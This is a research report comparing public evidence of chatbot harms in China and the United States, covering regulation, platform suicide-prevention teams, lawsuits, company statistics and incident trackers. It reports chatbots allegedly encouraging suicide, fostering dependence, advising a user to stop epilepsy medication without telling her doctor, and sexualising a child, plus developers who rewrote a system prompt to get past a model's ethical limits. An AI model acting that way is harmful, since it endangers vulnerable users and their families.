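The AI Safety Index offers an outside view of company practice. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers on published evidence and on the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The grades work like those of an American university, where 4.0 is an A and 1.0 a D. The December 2025 edition covered three Chinese developers:

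| Developer | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 1.12 | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | D− |

Anthropic scored highest, with 2.67 (a C+), and Meta scored 1.10, between Z.ai and DeepSeek. That edition did not grade ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu or Moonshot, so it has no score for the maker of China's most popular chatbot.

The index measures a company's openness better than it measures the safety of its chatbot. Companies score higher if they publish safety frameworks, whistleblowing policies and plans for controlling very powerful systems. The institute has acknowledged that voluntary disclosure is less common among Chinese companies and that they already face binding rules. DeepSeek could give officials a thorough safety assessment, as the filing process requires, and get no credit for it in the index because the assessment isn't public. A low score is fair criticism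 of a company that asks the public to trust it, but it doesn't show that the company's app is more likely to fail someone in distress.

### Douyin's suicide-prevention team

ByteDance has a much more developed system for helping people in danger on Douyin, its video app. In early 2024 a young man in Huangshi, Hubei province, reportedly posted "Goodbye to this world". The post reached Douyin's 24-hour suicide-prevention team within minutes, and the team shared it with five police stations in the city. Police worked out where he had filmed one of his videos, found him distraught in a local park and stopped him from killing himself.

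Oslobođenje reports that the story comes from a documentary Douyin released through Chinese state media in 2025. According to the documentary, the team successfully intervened in 400 suicide attempts in the first half of that year, or a little over two a day.

Kuaishou, a rival video platform, has run a similar scheme since 2018. It looks for users who seem suicidal, tries to calm them and works with police across the country. Xinhua Daily's *190 Lives Saved in 8 Months!* (2024), which Kuaishou reposted on its investor website, reports that the scheme saved 190 people between January and August 2024, or about 24 a month, compared with Douyin's 67.

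The difference between the two figures is weak evidence of which team is better, because Douyin has more users, the periods differ, and each company decides what counts as a success. A company that wants an impressive total could count someone who posted a sad song and then assured a caller that they were fine, along with clear cases such as someone whom police find in a park with a plan to die that night. Neither figure comes with the number of false alarms or of people the team missed, and nobody seems to have followed up the survivors.

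Even so, such teams probably save some lives. A suicidal crisis can pass within hours, so getting a person to safety that night can matter a great deal. The Huangshi case is specific enough to be believable, and a few hundred rescues a year is plausible for a platform of Douyin's size.

Douyin has also begun to look for victims of online abuse before they ask for help. 中国新闻周刊 describes the case of Cui Lili, whose employer raped her on a business trip and whose company then dismissed her. After a court hearing in September 2025, strangers flooded her comments with abuse, and she considered suicide three times. She did not think to delete or report the comments, and she did not know where the buttons were. By her next hearing, in April 2026, Douyin had new detection models and rules. Its staff phoned her beforehand, and the abuse did not return on the same scale.

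Her account shows why complaint figures leave out so much. The people in the worst state may be the least able to fill in a form. A system that relies on reports will therefore pick up a complaint about an overpriced AI girlfriend sooner than a case like Cui's.

The OECD's *Douyin Deploys AI Agent to Combat Online Harassment* reports that the upgraded system, which combines AI models with human reviewers, raised the number of at-risk users Douyin detects each day by 91.5 per cent and interventions for high-risk victims by 147 per cent. Without starting numbers, these percentages don't show how many people Douyin helped. Interventions could also have risen because there was more abuse.

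### Who would see the same message in Doubao?

If the young man in Huangshi had typed his goodbye to Doubao instead, no friend or stranger could have reported it. Only the software, or a ByteDance employee alerted by the software, could have detected the message. The published accounts of Douyin's team cover public posts and comments, and do not show that this team or a similar one monitors Doubao's private chats. When Colville tested Doubao by posing as a suicidal user, it offered hotline numbers, which leaves the user to make a call they may not be able to make.

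ByteDance could build such a system. The conversations pass through its servers, and Chinese apps must link accounts to a verified identity, usually through a mobile number, so police could often find a user even without a video to locate. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, said in National Business Daily's *AI拟人化新规正式落地* (2026) that private one-to-one conversations make these services especially hard to supervise. That is true for regulators, who can't browse the conversations as they would a comment section. The company has the text, but it must decide what the text means and whether to act on it.

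The workload could be very large. Suppose that one in 100,000 of Doubao's 382.3 million users clearly states suicidal intent in a given month. That rate is invented, but it would mean 3,823 people a month, or about 127 a day. Douyin's team counts two successes a day, though its staff must look at many more cases than that. Doubao would probably still need a much bigger team than Douyin, because people tell a chatbot things they would not post publicly.

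There are serious objections to sending the police. Users who learn that a confession may bring officers to their door may stop confessing, and then they won't even be offered a hotline. The BBC article describes the Douyin documentary as a glimpse of the surveillance China has built to monitor how people use technology. Software that detects despair in private messages could also be used to detect political dissent. But the person in the park is alive because someone read his post. A reasonable compromise might be to send police only when someone is in immediate danger and have trained counsellors handle other cases.

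The 2026 rules push companies in this direction, but mainly for companion services. The duty to contact a guardian or emergency contact clearly applies to Maoxiang, where ByteDance sent its companion users, but only arguably to Doubao. Maoxiang had 4.7 million monthly users in December 2025, according to TNW, and Doubao had about 80 times as many by June.

### What must a company report to the state?

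China's most detailed reporting duty is for cybersecurity. The CAC's measures on reporting national cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. They sort incidents into four grades, and a company must report any in the top three. These include leaks of more than a million people's personal information and direct economic losses of more than 5 million yuan. An ordinary network operator has four hours to tell the provincial CAC office, while an operator of critical infrastructure has one hour. The company must also send a full account of the causes and the response within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

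Whether this covers a conversation that harms someone depends on the definition. A cybersecurity incident is an event that damages a network, an information system, or the data and business applications in it, and has a negative effect on the state, society or the economy. Causes can include attacks, human actions, and software defects. If hackers made Doubao urge users to hurt themselves, the attack would clearly fit the definition. If Doubao did so unprompted, only the user would be harmed, because its servers would be running normally and its data would be intact.

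A company would therefore have a strong legal case that these measures don't require it to report a suicide. A regulator could answer that a dangerous reply is a software defect, which the definition mentions. But the definition also requires the defect to harm the system or its applications, and a suicide doesn't easily fit that description.

The same problem arises with false information. If Doubao had told 10,000 people that a refund fee was 525 yuan lower than it really was, and they had then cancelled their flights, the total loss could reach 5.25 million yuan, which is above the threshold. But no system would have broken, and the measures seem to have been written for hacks and server crashes. The size of the loss matters only if the event counts as a cybersecurity incident.

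The 2023 rules on generative AI come closer, because they require a provider to report illegal content that it discovers. Since the rules forbid content that harms people's physical or mental health, a provider would probably have to report a reply that encouraged suicide. But the duty depends on the content, so a provider would have to report such a reply even if it harmed no one, and wouldn't have to report that a user had become dangerously dependent on a chatbot whose replies broke no rules.

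| Event | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Leak of over a million users' personal data | Report to the authorities, usually within four hours |
| Chatbot encourages suicide | Stop and correct it, and report the illegal content once discovered |
| User of a companion clearly states a plan for suicide | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| User of a companion becomes dependent | Show a reminder that it is an AI |
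| General assistant misquotes a refund fee | No clear duty to report |

Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a company must notify the authorities of even a small data leak and tell the people affected, unless it has taken steps that effectively prevent harm to them. A user whose chats leak is therefore more likely to find out than a parent whose child received hundreds of dangerous replies.

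The assessments under the 2026 rules could fill part of the gap, since companies must describe how they handled users in extreme situations. But a company writes one when it launches or changes a service, or when it reaches a certain size. The only other specific trigger that 解, 任 and 周 list is a risk to national security, the public interest or something similar. A single death might count as a risk to the public interest if it became a scandal, but the company could easily decide that it didn't if only the family knew.

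Reports of both kinds go to officials, whom the rules don't require to publish them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the state knows of serious cases that never reached a newspaper. It may equally have received very few reports of such cases, because nothing defines psychological harm as a category to report.

### A summons and a prison sentence

The CAC usually starts by summoning a company's managers to a formal interview, where officials tell them to correct a problem. In June 2025, its Shanghai office summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, a companion app, over harmful content involving minors, according to Southern Metropolis Daily. The company had to fix its content and protect children better. A summons carries no fine, but it makes the problem public and serves as a warning that harsher action may follow.

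The same month, the website of China National Radio reported that an AI chat app had drawn a 10-year-old girl into sexual conversation and encouraged her to cut her wrist, and that a character kept sending her explicit messages after she gave her age. National Business Daily recounts this in two sentences, without naming the app or making clear whether the girl injured herself. If the original report is accurate, this is among the most serious cases in the Chinese record, and it involves a real child, whereas in the newspaper tests of companion apps, adults posed as children.

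The summons seems to have only partly worked. A year later, Zhumengdao was one of the two companion apps that tried to check age in Southern Metropolis Daily's test, but a character in its minor mode still agreed to be the supposed child's boyfriend or girlfriend. Officials can easily verify that an age check exists, but they would have needed a longer conversation with the chatbot to find this failure.

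In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted two Alien Chat developers of producing obscene material for profit. One received four years in prison and the other 18 months. The companion app had launched in 2023, and by the time police intervened it had about 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, and had taken 3.63 million yuan in membership fees.

Investigators examined 12,495 stretches of conversation from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of them, or 29 per cent, as obscene. The case depended heavily on the app's system prompt. The court found that the developers had written and revised it to get around the underlying model's ethical limits, so that the model would keep producing sexual content. This made it harder for the developers to blame the users or the model.

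Both men appealed, and the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court held a hearing in January 2026. The difficult question is who produces a text that a user and a model write together in private. The defence could say that the developers never wrote or saw most of it, that users chose the direction, and that a private chat is unlike a film sold to the public. The prosecution could reply that the developers designed the app to generate such text and charged people for it. Both arguments have some force, but the system prompt supports the prosecution's because it is evidence of what the developers wanted the model to do.

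Prosecutors did not have to prove that any user had been harmed. This law would not have covered a companion chatbot that made a lonely adult give up his friends but never mentioned sex. Chinese criminal law has covered obscenity for decades but has no offense for causing emotional dependence, so the prison sentences partly reflect which laws prosecutors already had.

### Data and campaigns

Regulators also act readily when an app collects too much personal information. In May 2025 the National Cyber and Information Security Notification Centre, which works with the police, named 35 apps that had broken the rules, two of them chatbots. Zhipu's app, Qingyan, had collected more personal information than users had agreed to, and Kimi had collected information with no direct connection to its functions.

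The notice did not specify what the information was or accuse either company of misusing it, so the finding is limited evidence of harm. But regulators can readily test for such violations, while they have no comparable way to measure whether a chatbot has made someone lonelier. A technician can record what an app collects, compare the result with its privacy policy and repeat the test.

In January 2025 researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company outside China, found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys for the company's systems. DeepSeek deserves credit for closing it soon after Wiz got in touch, but that couldn't undo any copying that had already taken place. For someone who has told a chatbot about an illness or an affair, a leak like this could do more damage than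 a bad answer.

The CAC also runs campaigns in which its offices across the country focus on one kind of problem for a few months. In April 2025 it began one against the misuse of AI. By June, according to the CAC, it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content and acted against 3,700 accounts. The targets included tools that undress people in photographs or clone voices without consent, and tutorials for making such tools.

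Those figures are hard to connect with consumer chatbots. The 3,500 products include mini-programs and agents, many of them probably tiny. Removing one tool that makes nude images of classmates may do more good than deleting 10,000 trivial posts. The figures measure how much officials did, but not how much harm there was before the campaign or how quickly the banned tools came back under new names.

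A second campaign, against "chaos" in AI applications, began in April 2026, the same month the government issued the rules on human-like AI. Southern Metropolis Daily lists material that violates the rights of minors and violent or vulgar content among the campaign's priorities. Such content is a real danger to children, and a reviewer can recognise it from one screenshot. A reviewer can't recognise flattery that goes on for months that way.

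### Penalties under the 2026 rules

The rules on human-like AI also let officials impose fines of up to 200,000 yuan and issue public notices of criticism, which Oslobođenje describes as public shaming. A notice would hurt ByteDance or Alibaba more than a fine. It is unclear whether a regulator has used any of these penalties yet.

Even if no company has been fined, the rules changed the largest products before anyone had to enforce them. A content-safety specialist told Southern Metropolis Daily that the big companies took their characters offline before finishing the new safety assessments required of them. Xue also attributes the withdrawals to the cost of compliance and uncertainty about what the rules allow. The companies preferred closing a feature to finding out what officials would punish.

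Smaller companion companies can't do that without closing altogether. One told the newspaper it would tighten its compliance but planned no major changes to its business. It matters a great deal to these companies who has to notice a problem. Xue believes providers carry most of the responsibility. If an account has passed an age check but its owner talks like a child, Xue says, the company must check again. Officials can pose as children, as reporters have, to test whether it does.

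Officials will find some violations much faster than others. On the day the rules took effect, Miaowu Xiaoshouji still had a sexualised character described as a 16-year-old girl in its public library, where an official could find her in minutes. An official trying to catch a character that slowly persuades one user to trust nobody else would need that user's conversations, and usually a complaint from somebody who had read them.

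## How does the Chinese evidence compare with the Western?

The Western record, most of it American, includes named people who died, extracts from their conversations with chatbots, and one company's estimate of how many users talk about suicide. Nothing comparable about a Chinese consumer chatbot has become public. Much of the difference exists because families who sue in American courts can quote the chat logs in their complaints. The two records are more similar in surveys and outside tests.

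### What American lawsuits have made public

The public knows some of what ChatGPT told 16-year-old Adam Raine because his parents sued OpenAI and quoted the chatbot at length. In one passage, it told him that his brother knew only the side of him that he chose to show, and added, "And I'm still here. Still listening. Still your friend." According to the China Media Project, the parents also allege in the lawsuit that OpenAI ignored a growing number of flagged keywords in his account.

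Singer and Sheehan describe two more cases. The mother of the Florida teenager who had grown attached to a Character.AI character sued the company and Google, alleging that the character subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The parties settled. Another lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the delusions of a Connecticut man who killed his mother and then himself.

Families from other countries have also sued in California. Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon, lost his 15-year-old son Mathias to suicide in April 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT became a kind of philosophy mentor to Mathias, romanticised death, and did not end the conversation or alert emergency services when Mathias talked about suicide. Lebanese investigators examined the boy's devices, but the family heard nothing for three months, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit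 Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Habib eventually found American lawyers.

The most detailed case involves a Chinese citizen, Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer from Jiangsu province who lived in Seattle and took lamotrigine to control her epilepsy. After Amazon cut her job, she worried that the drug was affecting her speech and would hurt her job interviews. Her parents allege that ChatGPT gave her a plan to go from 400 milligrams a day to none in about 25 days and advised her not to tell her doctor. She died in February 2026.

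The medical examiner attributed the 31-year-old engineer's death to epilepsy and found the drug in her blood at a fifth of the therapeutic level, according to 凤凰网's *31岁华人女工程师停药后死亡，家属指控ChatGPT指导减药并起诉OpenAI* (2026). A New York Times analysis of her chat logs, cited in the article, found that she expressed worry about reducing her medication at least 158 times. When she described confusion and memory gaps, ChatGPT said her brain was readjusting. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care.

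In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33. The rise doesn't show that ChatGPT had become more dangerous, because lawsuits can follow months after the events, and other families learn from publicised cases that they can sue. Some of the suits concern harms other than death. The litigation group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three in October, one over Mathias Habib's death and two over harm to users' mental health.

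The central legal question in San Francisco is whether a chatbot is a product or a service, a question the Hangzhou Internet Court has already answered for China. That court treated a chatbot as a service and required the user to prove fault. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would protect it from strict product liability. The families call it a product and say its design put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. If OpenAI wins this argument, American families will face a standard closer to the Chinese one.

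A lawsuit in the United States can make a lot of evidence public even if it fails. In California, the names of the company and the plaintiffs, and often the chatbot's exact words, are public from the day the family sues. The Hangzhou court, by contrast, did not name the company behind the chatbot.

### States, federal regulators and California's law

American states have also started to sue chatbot companies. Kentucky was the first, suing the maker of Character.AI in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June, a month after state prosecutors reviewed chat logs and opened a criminal investigation.

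On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving parents and other customers by saying its products were safe. The states' examples include encouragement of suicide, violence and delusions, as well as dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

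A state alleging deception can compare what OpenAI promised with what it knew, while a parent suing for wrongful death must connect the chatbot to a particular death. The state suits may therefore reveal more about what the company knew than about how often people are harmed.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, began an inquiry into how several leading chatbots affect children. It has since confirmed a separate investigation into dangers to consumers from OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Telecompaper's *FTC confirms investigation into AI companies over safety concerns*. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the agency had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. A subpoena can force a company to hand over documents, but the public may not see them for years, if ever. For now, outsiders can see about as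 little of the FTC's evidence as they can of the assessments that Chinese companies send to the CAC.

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, resembles China's rules on human-like AI. Both require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, suggest a break after long use (three hours in California, two in the Chinese draft), and direct people at risk of suicide to help. It is not entirely clear whether either covers general assistants or only companion chatbots.

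The Californian and Chinese rules differ most in enforcement. California lets users sue for damages, according to Singer and Sheehan, and gives companies more freedom in how they reduce the risk. China specifies more of the details, including a call to a guardian or emergency contact, and leaves enforcement mainly to officials. As a result, evidence in California tends to end up in public court files, while in China it goes into reports that officials need not publish.

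American law may require less of companies in an emergency than Chinese law does. After a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company said it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn. China's requirement to contact someone covers users who threaten to hurt themselves, so it might not have applied to the gunman. But it would clearly cover a companion app's user who said they planned to kill themselves.

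### What OpenAI counted

In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". It also estimated that 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added.

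ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts 0.15 per cent of them at 1.2 million people a week. None of the six Chinese makers has published a similar figure.

The estimate depends on software that detects such conversations, and OpenAI says that finding a useful share of them means accepting some false alarms. If 0.10 per cent of users were truly at risk, and the software flagged all of them but also wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the other users, the estimate would be 0.15 per cent. A third of the people counted would not have been at risk. The software could also miss people who only hint at their plans. OpenAI warns that the numbers may change materially as its methods improve.

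OpenAI also reported that, on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91 per cent of its newest model's replies met the company's standard, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI wrote the standard and ran the test, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 per cent of ratings. Even so, critics now have a specific figure to challenge, which they lack for Doubao.

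There are more independent tests of Western products than of Chinese ones, and the Western products did not do well. Brewster and colleagues ran 25 consumer chatbots through simulated teenage crises in 2025. Fewer than half of the responses were clinically appropriate, and only 36 per cent gave specific referrals to help, according to a summary in BAIC's newsletter. Companion chatbots did worst. Ryan McBain of Harvard Medical School has asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini questions about suicide ranging from low to high risk, according to Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025).

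### The two records side by side

| Kind of evidence | Western, mainly American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths alleged | Several named people, in lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI | No highly publicised case; one report that an app encouraged a 10-year-old to cut her wrist |
| Chat logs public | Extracts in court complaints; press analysis of Wan's logs | Users' screenshots and reporters' test conversations |
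| Company statistics | OpenAI's estimates for suicide, psychosis and attachment | None from the six makers on users in distress |
| Independent tests | Many, including one of 25 consumer chatbots | Two small crisis tests of the apps, newspaper tests of companion apps, and one large test of the models |
| Regulator data | State complaints are public; documents demanded by the FTC are not | Totals from enforcement campaigns; companies' safety assessments are not public |
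| Surveys | Include 20,847 American adults on AI use and depression | Include 8,563 pupils on homework and confiding in AI |

The Chinese record is weakest in the first three rows, which depend most on families and companies being willing, or forced, to release private conversations. Surveys and tests do not require such releases, and Chinese researchers and reporters have produced a good deal of both. A comparison based only on deaths would therefore confuse how dangerous the chatbots are with how much evidence each legal system makes public.

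### Weaknesses of the Western record

Nearly everything known about the American deaths comes from people who are suing. Their lawyers choose the most damaging passages from months of conversation, so a reader doesn't see the hundreds of other replies, in which the chatbot may have urged the person to get help. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has yet tested the claim that the reduced dose contributed to Wan's death. The Character.AI settlement gave the mother some resolution but did not establish what caused her son's death.

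If the logs are as the family describes them, Wan's case has a physical link between the advice and her death: a plan to stop the drug, a low level of it in her blood, and death from the illness it controlled. Her parents would still have to show that she would have kept taking the drug without ChatGPT, since she had her own reasons to stop. The link is harder to establish in a suicide, because the person may have been in despair long before opening the app.

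Counting lawsuits also exaggerates the amount of independent evidence. The eight states share lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical, so the complaints are closer to one set of allegations than eight. Tech Justice Law had filed a dozen suits before its October cases. A firm with that much experience can recognise a promising case quickly, and it will prefer one with a sympathetic victim and shocking logs. People harmed by chatbots in less dramatic ways are mostly missing from the American record too.

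There is also no count of the people ChatGPT has helped. More than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning, and some of them probably called a hotline because the chatbot suggested it. They would have no reason to sue, and few would tell a newspaper, so the thirty-three lawsuits are not enough to tell whether ChatGPT does more harm than good to people in crisis.

### What 0.15 per cent of Doubao's users would mean

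The number of publicised cases (R = N × h × p) depends on the number of users, the rate of harm and the chance that a case becomes public. OpenAI's figure offers a way to see how much a lack of public cases could hide. Applied to Doubao's 382.3 million monthly users in June 2026, it gives

382,300,000 × 0.0015 ≈ 573,000

or about 570,000 people.

This is not an estimate for Doubao. OpenAI counted people who used ChatGPT in a given week, while QuestMobile counted people who opened Doubao at least once in a month. The users also differ in age, language and country. People who use Doubao to look things up may rarely mention their feelings, and some users may avoid confiding in an app linked to their phone number. A different detector might also produce quite a different percentage from the same conversations.

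The estimate is still useful because it is so large. If Doubao's true rate were a hundred times lower than ChatGPT's, about 5,700 people a month would still tell it something that suggested they were planning suicide. So the lack of publicised deaths can't plausibly mean that nobody in that state talks to Doubao. A ByteDance team prepared for one such user in 100,000, or about 3,800 people a month, would be somewhat short of staff at that lower rate and overwhelmed at ChatGPT's.

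Most of these people would not come to harm because of the chatbot, so h would be lower than 0.15 per cent. Suppose that a bad reply leads to serious harm for one in 10,000 of the 573,000, and that one in a hundred of those cases becomes public. About 57 people would be harmed in a month, and we would expect 0.57 public cases. If cases occur independently, the chance of seeing no public cases that month would be 56 per cent.

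A chatbot ten times safer would harm about six people, and the chance of no public case would be 94 per cent. A month without a public case would be unsurprising at either level of safety.

A longer period with no public cases is stronger evidence. Over a year at the same rates, the more dangerous chatbot should produce about seven public cases, and the chance of none would be only 0.1 per cent. But if one case in a thousand became public instead of one in a hundred, the expected number would fall below one, and a year with no public cases would again be about as likely as not. The absence of public cases can therefore rule out some combinations of h and p, but it can't show that h is low unless someone has measured p.

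The American lawsuits provide a rough check on whether Doubao is too small to have had such cases. ChatGPT has had 33 suits with 800 million users. At that rate, an app of Doubao's current size would have about 16. Even with the roughly 140 million users Doubao had in June 2025, it would have about six, and the probability of having none by chance would be about 0.3 per cent.

This calculation mixes weekly and monthly users, and one lawsuit tends to lead to others, so the true odds could be much higher. But user numbers probably aren't the whole explanation. Either Doubao harms a smaller share of its users in this way, or the harm is much less likely to become public.

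### Safer products

Colville takes the more favourable view of the Chinese companies. He thinks their chatbots "may be far ahead of Silicon Valley" in protecting children, though he strongly criticises their political censorship. He calls his findings "damning" for OpenAI. His main evidence is that DeepSeek, Doubao and Ernie all urged him to get help when he posed as a suicidal user.

If he is right, h is lower in China. But the larger SAFE-Teen test, which didn't include Doubao, found that Chinese models did slightly worse than the others on average.

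Colville was also comparing the Chinese apps with ChatGPT as it was in the Raine case, and ChatGPT has changed since then. Wan's parents blame GPT-4o, an older model. Experts who worked with OpenAI found that the model it released in October 2025 gave 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide. Even if the Chinese apps were safer than ChatGPT was then, they may not be safer than it is now. The allegations have continued, though, including over the death of Mathias Habib six months after OpenAI announced the update.

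Safer products probably explain at most part of the gap. The apps were cautious in a handful of tests, which is evidence that they are safer. But a difference large enough to account for the missing cases should also have appeared in the bigger test, unless the apps' own filters make them much safer than the models alone.

### Controlled media

Thorbecke is less willing to credit the products. She allows that Chinese developers "may be doing something right", but considers it just as likely that such cases would never be reported in China's controlled media. She thinks painful stories about AI are less likely to surface because the government has made spreading the technology a priority. She concludes that cases like Raine's probably exist but aren't becoming public. She also wants China to be more open if it hopes to lead the world in AI safety.

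She argues from how the Chinese media work in general and doesn't cite a suppressed case or an order to editors. Her argument is a sound reason to expect a low p, but it isn't evidence that any particular death was hidden.

Chinese media do cover chatbots and suicide when the chatbot is American, so the subject itself is clearly not forbidden. 凤凰网 published its detailed account of Wan's death two days after her parents sued. In November, 齐鲁壹点's *美国13岁女孩用谷歌AI策划自杀及葬礼，父母起诉谷歌AI伤害女儿* (2026) relayed an AFP report about an American couple who accuse Google's Gemini of helping their 13-year-old daughter plan her suicide on a school laptop.

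Chinese editors can easily publish these stories because they embarrass a foreign company whose product isn't offered in mainland China. A death linked to Doubao would involve one of the country's biggest technology companies. Still, Chinese reporters have criticised domestic products quite harshly. Southern Metropolis Daily tested ByteDance's Maoxiang and named it, and China National Radio's website reported the case of the 10-year-old girl.

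Later accounts of that case did not name the app, and neither did the state broadcaster's story about the five-year-old with violent tantrums. That may reflect caution about accusing a company without proof. American newspapers are cautious about this too, but they can often quote a public lawsuit. Media control and weak litigation therefore reinforce each other, because a Chinese reporter has fewer court documents to rely on and more to fear from getting a story wrong.

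The foreign coverage might gradually make families more likely to suspect chatbots. A parent in Jiangsu who has read about Wan, for example, now has a reason to check a dead child's conversations with Doubao. If suspicion becomes more common and still no case appears, suppression or safer products would become a more convincing explanation than ignorance.

### Weaker incentives to sue

The evidence for this explanation is the most direct. In California, a family can claim strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death, with help from specialist lawyers. Under the Hangzhou court's approach, a Chinese family would have to prove fault. The two best-known Chinese plaintiffs also stood to gain little money. Liang asked for 9,999 yuan and lost, while the lawyer whom Baidu's AI called a convict won but received no damages.

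Foreign families' choices also suggest that American courts attract cases. Besides the Habibs, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in California over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. Both families had an obvious reason to sue there, since OpenAI is based in San Francisco. But if Mathias Habib had used an app made by a company in Beirut, his father might have been left waiting for the Lebanese police.

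The lawsuit by Wan's parents is the closest thing to a direct comparison. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes Wan as a Chinese national, and her family sued within nine months of her death, so there is no reason to assume that Chinese parents are unwilling to sue over a chatbot. But this is only one family, and their daughter had lived and died in the United States, where lawyers and reporters were already looking for such cases.

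Weak incentives to sue can't be the whole explanation. Chinese users do sue for small sums, and one sued Doubao's operator over a burial date. The law also protects life more strongly than money, so a bereaved family would have a better claim than Liang did. A parent could also post screenshots online without suing, as the user whom Yuanbao insulted did. For many deaths to stay hidden, most families would have to be unaware of the conversations, unwilling to talk, or unable to get anyone to publish them.

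### Different patterns of use

The American cases usually involve very heavy use. By 2025 Wan was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT and saw it as a friend. Raine talked to it for months. The average Doubao user spent less than five minutes a day in the app in June, in visits of under two minutes. If long conversations weaken a chatbot's safeguards, people who ask quick questions are at less risk.

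But a comparison with the average is unfair, because Wan was not an average ChatGPT user either. China also has heavy users, such as the woman who recreated her former boyfriend in Doubao and exchanged about 140 messages a day with the chatbot. Thorbecke mentions widespread reports that young Chinese people, under pressure from competition and an uncertain economy, are turning to AI for therapy and companionship, and the survey of 8,563 pupils supports this. Confiding in a chatbot is evidently common in China, though nobody outside the companies knows how many people do it for hours.

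Chinese users have also had less time to form such attachments. Wan and Mathias Habib had both used ChatGPT since 2023, Habib at first for schoolwork and photo captions. Doubao came out the same year, but nearly two-thirds of its users in June 2026 had joined in the previous twelve months. If the danger comes from years of growing reliance, many of them haven't used Doubao long enough to face it, and the Chinese record could look different in 2028 even if the product doesn't change.

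## What do worldwide incident trackers miss?

An incident tracker is a public database of AI incidents, usually compiled from news reports. The two main ones are the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which the OECD runs, and the AI Incident Database, which human editors maintain. Both miss harms that Chinese court files and newspapers leave out, unless someone has made them public elsewhere. The AI Incident Database also lacks several cases that the Chinese press covered widely. In early December 2026, it listed at least 32 incidents involving ChatGPT but none involving Doubao under its maker's name.

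### How the OECD's monitor works

Software does nearly all the work. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor then handles each event that mentions AI in four steps:

1. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem to have nothing to do with harm. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents (actual harm), hazards (harm that could plausibly follow) and unrelated events.
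2. The models classify each article in the event separately, and the majority decides. If two of three articles describe only a danger, the event becomes a hazard, whatever the first step decided.
3. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and details such as the country, using three articles from different outlets. Outlets that rank highly in their own country come first.
4. Software finds the ten existing summaries most similar to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether any of them describes a related event. If not, the monitor creates a new entry.

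The OECD named these models in 2025 and may have replaced them since. It doesn't list the languages it covers, but Chinese is among them. *AI-Generated Misinformation About Wang Yibo Highlights Risks of Model Hallucination* (2025), an entry about a fake apology from DeepSeek to a Chinese celebrity, includes an article from a Chinese news site. Other entries include articles in Japanese and Korean.

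The models analyse about 1,000 events a day and keep about ten, although the same page also gives an average of 30. At that volume, a classifier that wrongly kept one harmless event in 100 would add about ten false entries a day, as many as the lower figure for all entries. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

The OECD's monitor adds articles to an entry for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to be recorded as a separate event. This can inflate the count of Chinese cases that reach the foreign press slowly. For example, the Hangzhou court announced its hallucination ruling on 29 December, and English-language coverage appeared in January, so the monitor could easily have counted the lawsuit twice.

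### How the AI Incident Database works

Anyone can submit an article or document to the AI Incident Database, and a human editor judges whether it describes an incident and whether the database already has it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system and adequate evidence. There must also be harm, or a near miss, that probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the AI. Ordinary outages and wrong answers that nobody relied on don't qualify.

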